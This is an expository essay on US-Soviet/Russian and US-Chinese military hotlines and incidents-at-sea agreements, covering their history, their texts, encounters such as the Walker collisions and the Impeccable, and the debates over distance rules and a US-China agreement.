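# Military hotlines and incidents-at-sea agreements in real crises

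## What these channels are and what a crisis demands of them

Rival armed forces use military hotlines and incidents-at-sea agreements to try to stop an accident from turning into a war. A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries for urgent messages. An incidents-at-sea agreement sets rules for how two countries' ships and aircraft behave when they meet, and usually includes a procedure for complaints. Washington and Moscow created the early models of both during the Cold War, a hotline in 1963 and a naval agreement in 1972. The United States and China have made a series of their own since 1998. In September 2026 they agreed to add a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

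An encounter in the Baltic Sea in April 2016 is typical of what these arrangements have to deal with. Russian warplanes flew low past the USS Donald Cook, an American destroyer, about 70 kilometres from a Russian naval base, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The ship's officers did not know the pilots' orders. A pass meant to intimidate can look, for some seconds, like the start of an attack, and an officer who waits to be sure may lose the chance to defend the ship. Russian commanders could not tell from the destroyer's course alone whether it was asserting its right to sail there or collecting the signals that Russian radars give off when aircraft scramble. Admiral John Richardson, then the head of the US Navy, warned that summer that "even a slight miscalculation" at such close range could lead to a collision (Stars and Stripes, 2016).

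The Donald Cook encounter was an incident, meaning a dangerous or unexplained event between two sides that neither government has declared an act of war. If an aircraft had hit the ship, each government would have had to judge whether the other had meant it, mostly from its own side's reports. The danger would then be escalation, a step by either side that makes a confrontation more violent, wider or harder to stop.

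Diplomats class most of these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as notice or inspection, that lower the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its weapons. The Federation of American Scientists counts the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as one because it does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. Because such measures leave forces intact, two governments can sign them during an arms race, but their ships and aircraft also continue to encounter each other.

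A deconfliction line links military commands operating in the same area so they can keep their forces apart. It usually connects officers near the fighting, whereas a hotline connects capitals. Officials also use "deconfliction" more loosely, even for a single notice between governments. In February 2023, the White House told the Kremlin about President Biden's trip to Kyiv a few hours before he left, "for deconfliction purposes", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

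### Three jobs

These arrangements are used to prevent dangerous encounters, settle complaints afterwards, and communicate during a crisis. Prevention relies on rules that a ship's captain or a pilot can follow without asking anyone. Complaints can wait weeks while someone collects the photographs and logs. In a crisis, there are only hours to talk, sometimes less, and the people who have to talk are those senior enough to give orders.

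An arrangement that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. The 1972 agreement sets rules for encounters and sends information about incidents through naval attachés, the naval officers posted to each embassy. It also provides for a yearly meeting to review the record, but it does not give two leaders a way to reach each other at night.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the US and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998, is narrower still. Its text, *Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for annual meetings of two to three days, working groups, and special meetings if both sides agree, but not for a telephone link. Michael Green, a former Asia adviser on the US National Security Council, told The Christian Science Monitor about a maritime agreement of the later 1990s meant to let the American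 commander in the Pacific "get through quickly and directly" to his Chinese equivalent. "It didn't work," he said. If Green meant the MMCA, which seems likely, he was criticising it for failing to do something its text never provided for. American officials may still have hoped that regular meetings would lead to quick calls.

### Six steps from incident to action

For a warning to help once something has gone wrong, six things have to happen in order. Each can fail in its own way.

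1. Someone notices the incident. The crew nearest to it may miss it, or hide it from their own superiors.
2. One side sends a message. Officials may hold it back until they are sure of the facts, or find the line dead.
3. Someone answers. The other government may have nobody at the phone, or may decide not to pick up.
4. The message reaches a person with authority. A duty officer may be unable, or afraid, to pass bad news upward.
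5. That person believes it. A true explanation and a cover story can read the same.
6. That person acts on it. A leader may believe the message and still see more to gain from letting the crisis run.

Governments can write some of these steps into an agreement. In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the Washington–Moscow hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep the link working and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to reply.

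A later annex on crisis use of the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the US and Chinese defence ministries, does cover replies. The USC U.S.-China Institute has published the text. A ministry that wants a call proposes it in writing, normally with 48 hours' notice, though it may skip the notice in a crisis. The other ministry should respond within 24 hours and may offer a different official if the one requested is unavailable. But the mechanism is entirely voluntary, so a ministry can refuse a call during a crisis without violating the annex. Twenty-four hours is also much longer than an encounter like the Donald Cook's lasts.

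Getting a message believed is harder than delivering it. In 1950 China warned indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. The warnings reached Washington, but *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts that American officials did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously.

Outside observers cannot always tell where a message stopped. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged the American radio calls asking for the drone back and then ignored them. Observers cannot tell from the exchange alone whether the request failed to reach anyone who could grant it or reached such a person and was refused.

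All six steps held in the autumn of 2020. China's military feared that President Trump might start a crisis before the US election, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland count this as a success for the link, but they give part of the credit to unofficial (Track-2) meetings, which had helped alert the US defence establishment to the Chinese fears.

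### The main arrangements

Several of the dates need care because governments tend to announce a hotline more than once. President Clinton said in October 1997 that he and President Jiang Zemin would connect a presidential hotline, according to the White House's transcript of the *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin Joint Press Conference, 1997* (1997). The foreign ministers announced it again in April 1998. The two presidents opened it in May, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Beijing already had a line to President Yeltsin's office, which was operating by the start of May, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese-Russian Hotline Established* (1998). The Pentagon announced the formal agreement for the Defense Telephone Link on 29 February 2008 and expected the equipment to be working in March, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link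 U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (2008).

The present state of the Russian arrangements is less clear than that of the Chinese ones. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered "No" when asked whether the leaders' line was in use, but two reports differ on which line he meant. NDTV's *Special US-Russia Hotline To Defuse Crises Not In Use, Says Kremlin* (2024) identifies it as the current secure line between the presidents. TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) identifies it as the old hotline, which a newer protected channel with video has replaced, though Peskov added that nobody had used the newer one lately either. In both accounts, the presidents were not talking over a dedicated line at the time.

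The U.S.-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement was signed and took effect on 25 May 1972, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017). The U.S. and Russian navies held its annual meeting in Moscow in May 2021, the U.S. Navy reported in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Washington then cut off military contacts shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, according to Reuters's *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). This may or may not bring back the naval meetings.

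China broke off talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in Hawaii in April 2024, according to Defense News (2024). The latest annual session took place in Shanghai in November 2026. The delegations reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 rules of behavior, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Two months earlier, the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

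| Arrangement | Date | Who is connected | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Signed and in force 20 June 1963 | The two governments, for their leaders | Talking in an emergency | Leaders' line idle in November 2024, according to the Kremlin |
| The 1972 agreement | Signed and in force 25 May 1972 | The two navies, through naval attachés | Rules for encounters; complaints | Annual meeting held in May 2021; wider military dialogue to resume under a February 2026 agreement |
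| MMCA | Signed 19 January 1998 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | Annual session held 18–20 November 2026 |
| US–China presidential line | Opened May 1998 | The two presidents | Consultation on urgent and wider issues | One of the links that Beijing rarely uses in crises, according to Freeman and McFarland |
| Defense Telephone Link | Agreed February 2008; video added 2015 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Calls between senior defence officials, including in a crisis | China refused a call in February 2023; further memorandum on crisis communication promised in September 2026 |
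| 2014 rules of behavior | 2014 | Ships, and later aircraft, of the US and Chinese militaries | Non-binding rules for encounters | Under yearly review, most recently in November 2026 |

### Why rivals want the same line for different reasons

Two hostile governments share at least an interest in avoiding a war that neither chose. When the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". This interest can persist even when relations are very hostile. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Navy stopped regular contact with the Russian Navy but still held the yearly meeting on the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement.

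Countries can agree that accidents are bad and still disagree about what a channel should do about them. The American and Soviet navies both wanted rules, but they differed over whether the rules should set fixed distances or only describe proper conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute found that question still open 45 years after they signed their agreement.

Washington and Beijing are further apart, because they disagree about whether the encounters should happen at all. American officials assume that their ships and aircraft will operate near China, and they want a way to keep a mishap from escalating. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make drivers feel safe enough to go faster. By that reasoning, a reliable line would make American patrols near China less risky and so easier to continue, which gives Beijing some reason to leave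 the phone unanswered. Chinese officials also prefer to start with what they regard as the root cause, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests". The Peking University scholar Hu Bo adds that the weaker of two militaries cannot safely be as open as the stronger.

The difference shows in how each side describes the same talks. Officials of the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels and ways to "expediently and effectively communicate", according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman also spoke of avoiding miscalculation, but as part of carrying out the two presidents'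 consensus and building a stable relationship between the militaries. Accounts of the MMCA differ in a similar way. The American defence journal The Watch describes the MMCA's April 2025 session as concentrating on "unsafe and unprofessional" Chinese actions, while China Military Online gives the aim of the November 2026 session as the healthy development of military relations.

American specialists disagree about why Beijing leaves calls unanswered. Green thinks the reluctance is deliberate. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," he told The Christian Science Monitor in March 2023. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that unpredictability is a tactic. He blames the institution, in which officers are afraid to bring their superiors bad news. If Cha is right, a system that let a junior officer acknowledge a message without committing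 anyone might get more answers, but it would change little if Beijing is choosing not to answer, as Green thinks.

The 2020 call fits neither view perfectly. A Chinese general took it and seems to have welcomed it, so neither policy nor fear of superiors always prevents an answer. Freeman and McFarland point out that China thought an American attack might be coming and wanted to hear otherwise. One call is weak evidence, but it suggests that Beijing's readiness to talk depends largely on which side is frightened.

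## Writing rules for ships and aircraft

The rules that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972 addressed years of dangerous encounters between their navies. After the Second World War, the two sides' ships and aircraft met mostly near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to operate on every ocean, and its ships followed American carrier groups, aiming weapons, firing flares, shining searchlights at the crews and cutting in close. The naval historian David Winkler gives this account in *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996). The Americans took part too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, confronted a Soviet frigate in the Baltic in 1962 as captain of the USS Dewey, and described such encounters as "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, objected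 particularly to American jets flying low over Soviet ships.

### From the Walker collisions to the Moscow summit

On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker, sailing with a submarine-hunting group in the Sea of Japan, collided with a Soviet destroyer. A different Soviet destroyer hit it the next day. The Walker had been trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flight operations on the carrier USS Hornet, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012). Washington protested both collisions. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. On 16 April 1968 President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks with Moscow on "Safety on the Sea".

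Less than six weeks later, on 25 May, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo counts the crash among the events that led to the agreement, but the United States had already made its offer, and Moscow ignored it for another two and a half years. Pedrozo also wrongly dates the Walker collisions to two weeks before the crash, a year later than they happened.

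Moscow answered on 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet foreign ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires, that "competent organs" were ready to meet. Klosson guessed at two reasons. The British carrier Ark Royal had collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Mediterranean the evening before, killing Soviet sailors. Moscow was also about to release an American general whose plane had landed in Soviet Armenia by mistake, and may have wanted a friendly gesture to accompany the release. Winkler rejects the Ark Royal explanation because "no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly", and thinks the general's case explains only the timing.

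Winkler explains the Soviet motive for the talks by the state of the Soviet fleet. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, an American negotiator, Captain Robert Congdon, tried to talk to a young Soviet ship's commander whose hands were shaking. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and told him that the navy had grown so fast that it had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties, who knew the weapons but perhaps lacked maturity and ship-handling skill. He said the navy had invited the Americans "to implement some controls". Congdon was paraphrasing from memory two decades later, so the wording is approximate, but the worry fits what the Soviet delegation asked for in the talks, described below.

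The Soviets had other reasons to accept. Their merchant fleet had grown from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and Western navies could harass it. An agreement would also make the Soviet navy, long the junior service, the only one with a direct relationship to its American counterpart. It would oblige the US Navy to treat the Soviet navy as an equal. Winkler adds that neither side wanted to lose ships or start a war through an officer's bad judgement.

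John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. He and the Soviet chairman signed a provisional understanding that covered all the main American objectives. According to a White House memorandum forwarded by Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, they were able to agree partly because the Soviet side put off the subjects Warner had no authority to discuss, chiefly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until it gained something on those subjects in a second round of talks.

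An upcoming summit helped the talks. During the week of the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow in May 1972. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, reasoned that leaders like to have something to sign at a summit. "Baby, we have a deal here," he said, according to Winkler's article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The second round took place in Washington that May, days before Nixon left. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov in Moscow on 25 May.

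### What the text requires

Article II obliges captains to observe strictly the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, known as the Rules of the Road. This added little to what a good captain already did, but it made each navy answerable to the other for breaches of rules that applied to everyone. The International Maritime Organization adopted the modern version of those rules in October 1972, five months after the signing, and it took effect in 1977.

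Article III goes on to things that merchant ships seldom do to each other:

- **Distance.** Ships operating close together must remain well clear, so that there is no risk of collision.
- **Formations.** A ship near the other side's formation, a group of vessels sailing in a set pattern, must not manoeuvre in a way that hinders it. Formations in their turn must not manoeuvre in busy lanes where an international traffic scheme applies.
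- **Surveillance.** A ship may watch another, but it must "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision", in the words quoted by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*. It must also avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching.
- **Simulated attacks.** Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
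- **Signals.** Ships in sight of one another must use recognised signals, and must show the proper one when they are exercising with a submerged submarine.
- **Flight operations and refuelling.** A ship must keep well clear of vessels that are launching or recovering aircraft or taking on supplies under way, and must not hinder them.

Article IV requires pilots to use caution in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks on either, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. Article VI requires each government to give public warning of anything it plans on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual notice at three to five days.

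In the first year of the agreement, the two navies also worked out a table of extra signals, because the ordinary international code was not written for warships shadowing each other. A ship can use the table to signal, for example, that it is doing oceanographic work. The US Navy reissued the table in April 2021 in *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea*.

The first yearly review of the agreement produced a protocol, which the two sides signed in Washington on 22 May 1973. Each promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo both describe this narrow pledge, although some accounts say the protocol extended the whole agreement to merchant shipping. The pledge at least partly met Gorshkov's old complaint about cargo ships. The protocol protects civilian ships from the other side's forces but does not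 set rules for how civilian crews should behave towards warships, an omission that later became important in the argument over China.

### One encounter under the rules

Suppose the 1972 agreement had been in force when the Walker met the first Soviet destroyer. The Hornet is about to launch aircraft, so it must turn into the wind and hold a steady course for some time. The Soviet destroyer is following to watch, which it is entitled to do, and the Americans cannot order it away.

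The American ships signal what the carrier is about to do. Once the carrier begins launching aircraft, the Soviet captain has to stay well clear and leave it room to hold its course. His crew may photograph the aircraft and listen to the radios, but they may not swing a gun mount towards the flight deck for practice. If he comes too close, he breaks the agreement even if the ships never collide.

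The Walker's captain has duties as well. An escort that moves into a Soviet ship's path to force it aside creates the collision risk that the rules exist to prevent, and the agreement does not excuse this even if the Soviet ship misbehaved first. The captain can signal again, record the Soviet ship's position and bearing, and avoid contact. The complaint then goes to the Soviet naval attaché, who will want to know how close the Walker came.

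The text does not define "well clear", so a Soviet captain five hundred metres from the carrier could sincerely believe that he was complying while an American captain sincerely disagreed. The rules are even harder to apply to aircraft. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. Its pilot could argue that flying straight past a ship is neither a simulated attack nor an aerobatic display, but the Americans would answer that the pass was not cautious.

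### A number or a duty of care

The Soviet negotiators had wanted to close this gap with fixed minimum distances, and disagreement over them held up the first round after the two sides had agreed on most other issues. Fixed distances made sense for a navy worried about inexperienced captains, because a nervous young commander can obey an order to stay a given distance away more easily than an order to be prudent.

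The Americans refused a compulsory distance around warships for two reasons. Naval intelligence wanted its ships free to get close, and argued that the Soviets already had easier ways to look at American ships, since the ships admitted visitors during hundreds of foreign port calls. The delegation also feared setting a precedent for the law-of-the-sea negotiations then in progress. A compulsory distance would give a warship some control over the water around it, and a government could try to claim similar control off its coast.

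Moscow gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the subject, and its delegations raised it at later reviews. Pedrozo treats the proposal as an attempt to extract a concession, but Americans who took part told Winkler that it was probably benign and addressed a real concern. The Russians have kept their position. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, complained that the agreement still failed to specify "the distance of approach".

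Some Americans now support a distance limit. Moss, a researcher at the Naval War College, argued for one in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Modern sensors let ships and aircraft collect intelligence from further away, so a limit would restrict that work less than it would have in 1972, and radar and satellite navigation make a breach easy to prove. Moss is also concerned with self-defence, because American rules of engagement oblige a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, but nobody has defined when a fast, low pass shows such intent.

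A fixed distance would probably be more useful for judging complaints afterwards than for helping a captain during an encounter. An aircraft at 500 knots covers a kilometre in about four seconds, so a captain who sees one cross a one-kilometre line knows the pilot is breaking a rule but has almost no time to respond. The line might even make the encounter more dangerous, because if harmless pilots all stay outside it, a pilot who crosses it looks more like an attacker and the captain has more reason to shoot. The vague wording lets the captain assume the pilot means no harm, though it leaves the two sides to argue later about whether the pilot broke the rule.

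### Who negotiates, and what they leave out

Naval officers know what a ship can do in thirty seconds, and they will have to obey the rules. The Soviet side clearly preferred to negotiate with them. When Warner's delegation landed in Moscow, its hosts promised that it would not face the usual obstructions because the navy was running the talks.

But officers could not settle everything by themselves, because rules on distances raised questions about the law of the sea, and rules on close approaches raised questions about intelligence. In *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) therefore had the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepare the second round together. He also asked them whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. The outcome combined the two. The navies led the talks,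 with Okun from the State Department as Warner's deputy, and Warner and Gorshkov signed on behalf of their governments. The text was therefore written in naval terms, but neither navy could treat it as a private arrangement.

The negotiators also made agreement easier by leaving some subjects out. According to *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the Americans insisted that there be no rules for encounters between submarines, probably because a submarine's value depends on the other side not knowing where it is. A captain cannot signal his intentions, keep an agreed distance or complain about a near miss without revealing his submarine's position. The exclusion left some dangerous encounters without any rule, but proposing to include them might well have ended the talks.

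The agreement also nearly left out encounters between aircraft, because Warner's first instructions did not cover them. The Soviet side cared more about the subject and got it into the final text. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO countries, from Britain to Turkey, that signed similar agreements with Moscow.

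### The US–China rules of 2014

For years neither the United States nor China wanted to copy this model openly. Winkler, who advised the American delegation that negotiated the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, recalls that the delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. According to a news report carried by U.S. Pacific Command, China long opposed any agreement on military encounters because it would imply that China and the United States were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been.

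By 2014 the United States and China had concluded that they could not reconcile their readings of the law, but also could not let an accident wreck their relationship. That August a Chinese fighter made what Washington called a dangerous intercept of an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea. The near miss "energized the U.S. government" to get results before a November summit, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. After several rounds of talks, the two defence ministries signed the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) on 10 November. One annex defines terms and another sets rules for ships. The following September, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015) added a third annex for encounters between aircraft.

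Much of the memorandum resembles the 1972 text. Under its ship annex, crews should avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes. For signals, the memorandum relies on the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary code that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed at Qingdao in April 2014. *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* (Rajagopalan, 2014) reports that officers at that meeting described the code as no more than a "rules of the road" manual.

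**Legal force.** The 1972 agreement binds the two governments, while the 2014 memorandum is a non-binding understanding between ministries. Crews should follow the memorandum's air annex "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a qualification that The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) singles out. A pilot whose mission is to drive an American aircraft away could follow that wording and still fly dangerously. The annex also tells aircrew to avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", although The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that insults had played a part in any recent encounter.

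Critics on the legal site Lawfare argue that the air rules merely restate existing duties and add "ambiguity and confusion". The objection to repetition is weak, since Article II of the 1972 agreement also restated existing rules. The objection to ambiguity is stronger, because a pilot who departs from the 2014 rules can say that the mission required it, an excuse not open to a captain who breaks the collision regulations. Military experts quoted by NDTV also point out that the air rules have no enforcement mechanism. The 1972 agreement has none either, beyond complaints and meetings, so this cannot explain the difference in their reputations.

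The Center for Maritime Strategy notes that the memorandum covers military vessels and military aircraft, but China often uses coast guard and militia vessels instead. Lawfare cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which 73 per cent of 70 major incidents in the South China Sea since 2010 involved at least one Chinese law-enforcement vessel. Many of those incidents were between China and its neighbours, so the figure does not measure how often American ships have incidents with such vessels.

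The case of the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, shows the gap in practice. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded it in the South China Sea: a navy intelligence ship, two patrol vessels from civilian agencies and two cargo ships. The cargo ships carried out the dangerous maneuvers, trying to snag the cable that the Impeccable was towing and then stopping in front of it, which forced it into an emergency halt. Under the 2014 rules, only the Chinese navy ship would have had any obligations, and it took no direct part. Adding something like the 1973 protocol would not have changed this, because that protocol restrains navies from threatening civilians, and here civilian crews acting under government direction threatened a naval auxiliary. The ordinary collision regulations did apply to the cargo ships, but the Chinese navy did not have to answer for their conduct.

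**Disputed waters.** The Impeccable was in China's exclusive economic zone, the sea up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, where that country controls fishing, oil and other resources. China maintains that foreign military surveillance there is a hostile act that it may restrict. The United States maintains that control over resources gives a country no authority over other countries' warships. The 2014 memorandum does not settle this dispute, which is why both could sign it. Within days, China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called it a step forward, but predicted that it would not prevent some future incidents because the dispute remained.

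Apart from the legal disagreement, safety rules can conflict with a Chinese captain's orders. If the orders are to make an American ship leave, the approach will fail unless it makes the American crew uncomfortable. A rule that made every approach safe would also take away one of China's ways of objecting.

Washington and Moscow had a similar dispute, over a Soviet claim that foreign warships needed permission to pass through its territorial sea. On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Caron and Yorktown, which had entered waters off Crimea to challenge that claim. The 1972 agreement did not prevent the collision. The two governments then spent eighteen months on the legal question, and in September 1989 Moscow accepted that warships could pass without notice or permission. The United States and China have reached no comparable settlement.

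### The argument over a US–China version

American officers and scholars have regularly proposed a full incidents-at-sea agreement with China. Admiral Timothy Keating did so in 2007, before taking over US Pacific Command. After the Impeccable encounter, Hans Kristensen wrote that an agreement on military operations was "long overdue", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* suggests the 1972 text as the model. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* dismisses the 1998 consultative agreement as little more than a promise "to talk about talking".

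Pedrozo's 2012 article is the fullest case against a new agreement with China. Pedrozo, who had been a legal adviser in investigations under the 1998 agreement, grants that a new one could in theory reduce miscalculation, but he thinks the harm would outweigh this benefit. He expects China to use the negotiations to seek a ban on American operations near its coast, starting with stand-off distances, and he doubts that American negotiators would resist as they had with Moscow. The Soviet proposal concerned distances from ships and aircraft, whereas he expects China to seek distances from its territory. But a government that wants the patrols to end has a strong reason to seek the second after getting the first.

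Several of his other arguments rest on the state of the Chinese navy at the time. In 2012 China had no aircraft carrier in service, while the United States had eleven. China has since commissioned three. He warned that an agreement would wrongly treat the Chinese navy as the US Navy's equal and help it win a larger share of the defence budget. He also thought a Cold War instrument was unsuited to a relationship that both governments described as cooperative, and noted that Chinese military pilots had behaved much more professionally since the 2001 collision, though the P-8 intercept followed in 2014.

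His objection about coverage has held up better over time. He writes that civilian agencies were responsible for the overwhelming majority of Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and that an agreement between navies would not bind them. Supporters could reply that a new agreement might explicitly name coast guards and state-directed vessels, but Beijing would first have to admit that it directs those vessels.

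Finally, Pedrozo argues that the rules already exist. He quotes Admiral Gary Roughead, then the head of the US Navy, who said when asked about an agreement with China, "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." Pedrozo wanted both navies to use the existing code of signals and safe conduct, and in 2014 they more or less did so. The confrontations continued, which counts against his view that the available measures were enough but supports his suspicion that Beijing would disregard new ones.

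Winkler, writing in 2023, is also disappointed with the US–China documents, but he argues that they already contain nearly everything in the 1972 agreement and were signed at too low a level. One Chinese ministry's signature does not bind the whole government, he argues, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts it had agreed to, usually over Taiwan. An accord signed on behalf of the two heads of government might be harder to suspend. Incidents might also be handled more privately under it. Soviet admirals could admit a pilot's mistake in closed meetings, while the US and Chinese militaries now tend to publish their videos first.

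Rank is only a partial guarantee, however. The 1972 agreement had it, but Washington still postponed the 1985 review from May to November after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. Winkler also raises the harder problem that Chinese crews may be following orders. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he believed they had been told to be more aggressive. The Soviet captain in Leningrad, by contrast, wanted rules because he feared what his young commanders might do by mistake. If Paparo is right, many of the Chinese crews are doing what their superiors want, and better wording would change little until those superiors wanted something else.

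Pedrozo thought that as China's navy began to operate further from home, China might come to value the freedom to sail off other countries' coasts, much as the Soviet Union changed its position on innocent passage in 1989. Chinese forces were already conducting military activities in other countries' economic zones when he wrote.

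## Reporting incidents and reviewing them each year

The 1972 agreement has no court, inspectors or penalties. A captain who thinks a ship from the other navy has broken the agreement can complain, and the other navy can answer or ignore the complaint. Urgent complaints go to the naval attaché, and the rest wait for the meeting the two navies are supposed to hold each year.

### From the bridge to the conference table

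The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) sets out how to report possible violations of the 1972 agreement. If a Russian jet flies low past an American destroyer in the Baltic, for example, the crew films it, and the officers on the bridge log the time, the ship's position and the distance. The ship then sends a visual information report to the command responsible for its region. Staff there judge whether the pass broke the agreement and must report a violation within 15 days of the encounter. Naval headquarters examines the doubtful cases before the yearly meeting. Vice Admiral W. R. Merz released the order in March 2022 because crews and staffs were reporting too little.

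One likely reason for the gaps is that the Navy judges the same encounter by two sets of criteria. A staff officer who rates a pass "safe and professional" under the guidance on photographs may see no reason to go further, although the pass could still count as a violation of the agreement. Other violations, such as a simulated attack from beyond visual range, leave nothing to film. Merz told staffs to report an event as a violation when in doubt. He wrote that underreporting produced "an incomplete picture that constrains our position" at the yearly consultations. A delegation whose crews keep poor records has fewer incidents to raise than its hosts, so each navy has a reason to bring a long list that will include some weak entries.

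Serious complaints need not wait for the annual meeting. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the two navies exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés. The US Navy gives its complaints to the Russian attaché in Washington, and the Russian navy gives its complaints to the American attaché in Moscow. This takes far longer than a telephone call, but it lets naval officers compare a complaint with their own ships' logs before the foreign ministries take it up.

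The navies take turns hosting the yearly review. At the first, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American delegation and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, first deputy chief of the Soviet Navy's main staff, led the Soviet delegation. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Weinel told his officers not to posture or look for secrets, and to "admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right". The ban on spying was practical, since Soviet officers were unlikely to explain how their ships operated if they thought the Americans were collecting intelligence.

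The visit began badly because the Soviet luggage missed its connection in New York. When Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and for the rest of his stay he told people that Weinel was an honest man.

Outsiders learn little about what happens at the meetings. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) gives the date, the place and the general subjects, which were Russian intercepts of American aircraft and encounters between ships during the past year. A U.S. Navy photograph from 2021 shows Rear Admiral Shawn Duane, head of the American delegation, signing a document with his Russian counterpart. DefenseMirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions* noted that the announcement of that meeting omitted what the delegates had discussed. The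 secrecy probably made it easier for Soviet delegations to admit fault, which Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command reports they sometimes did.

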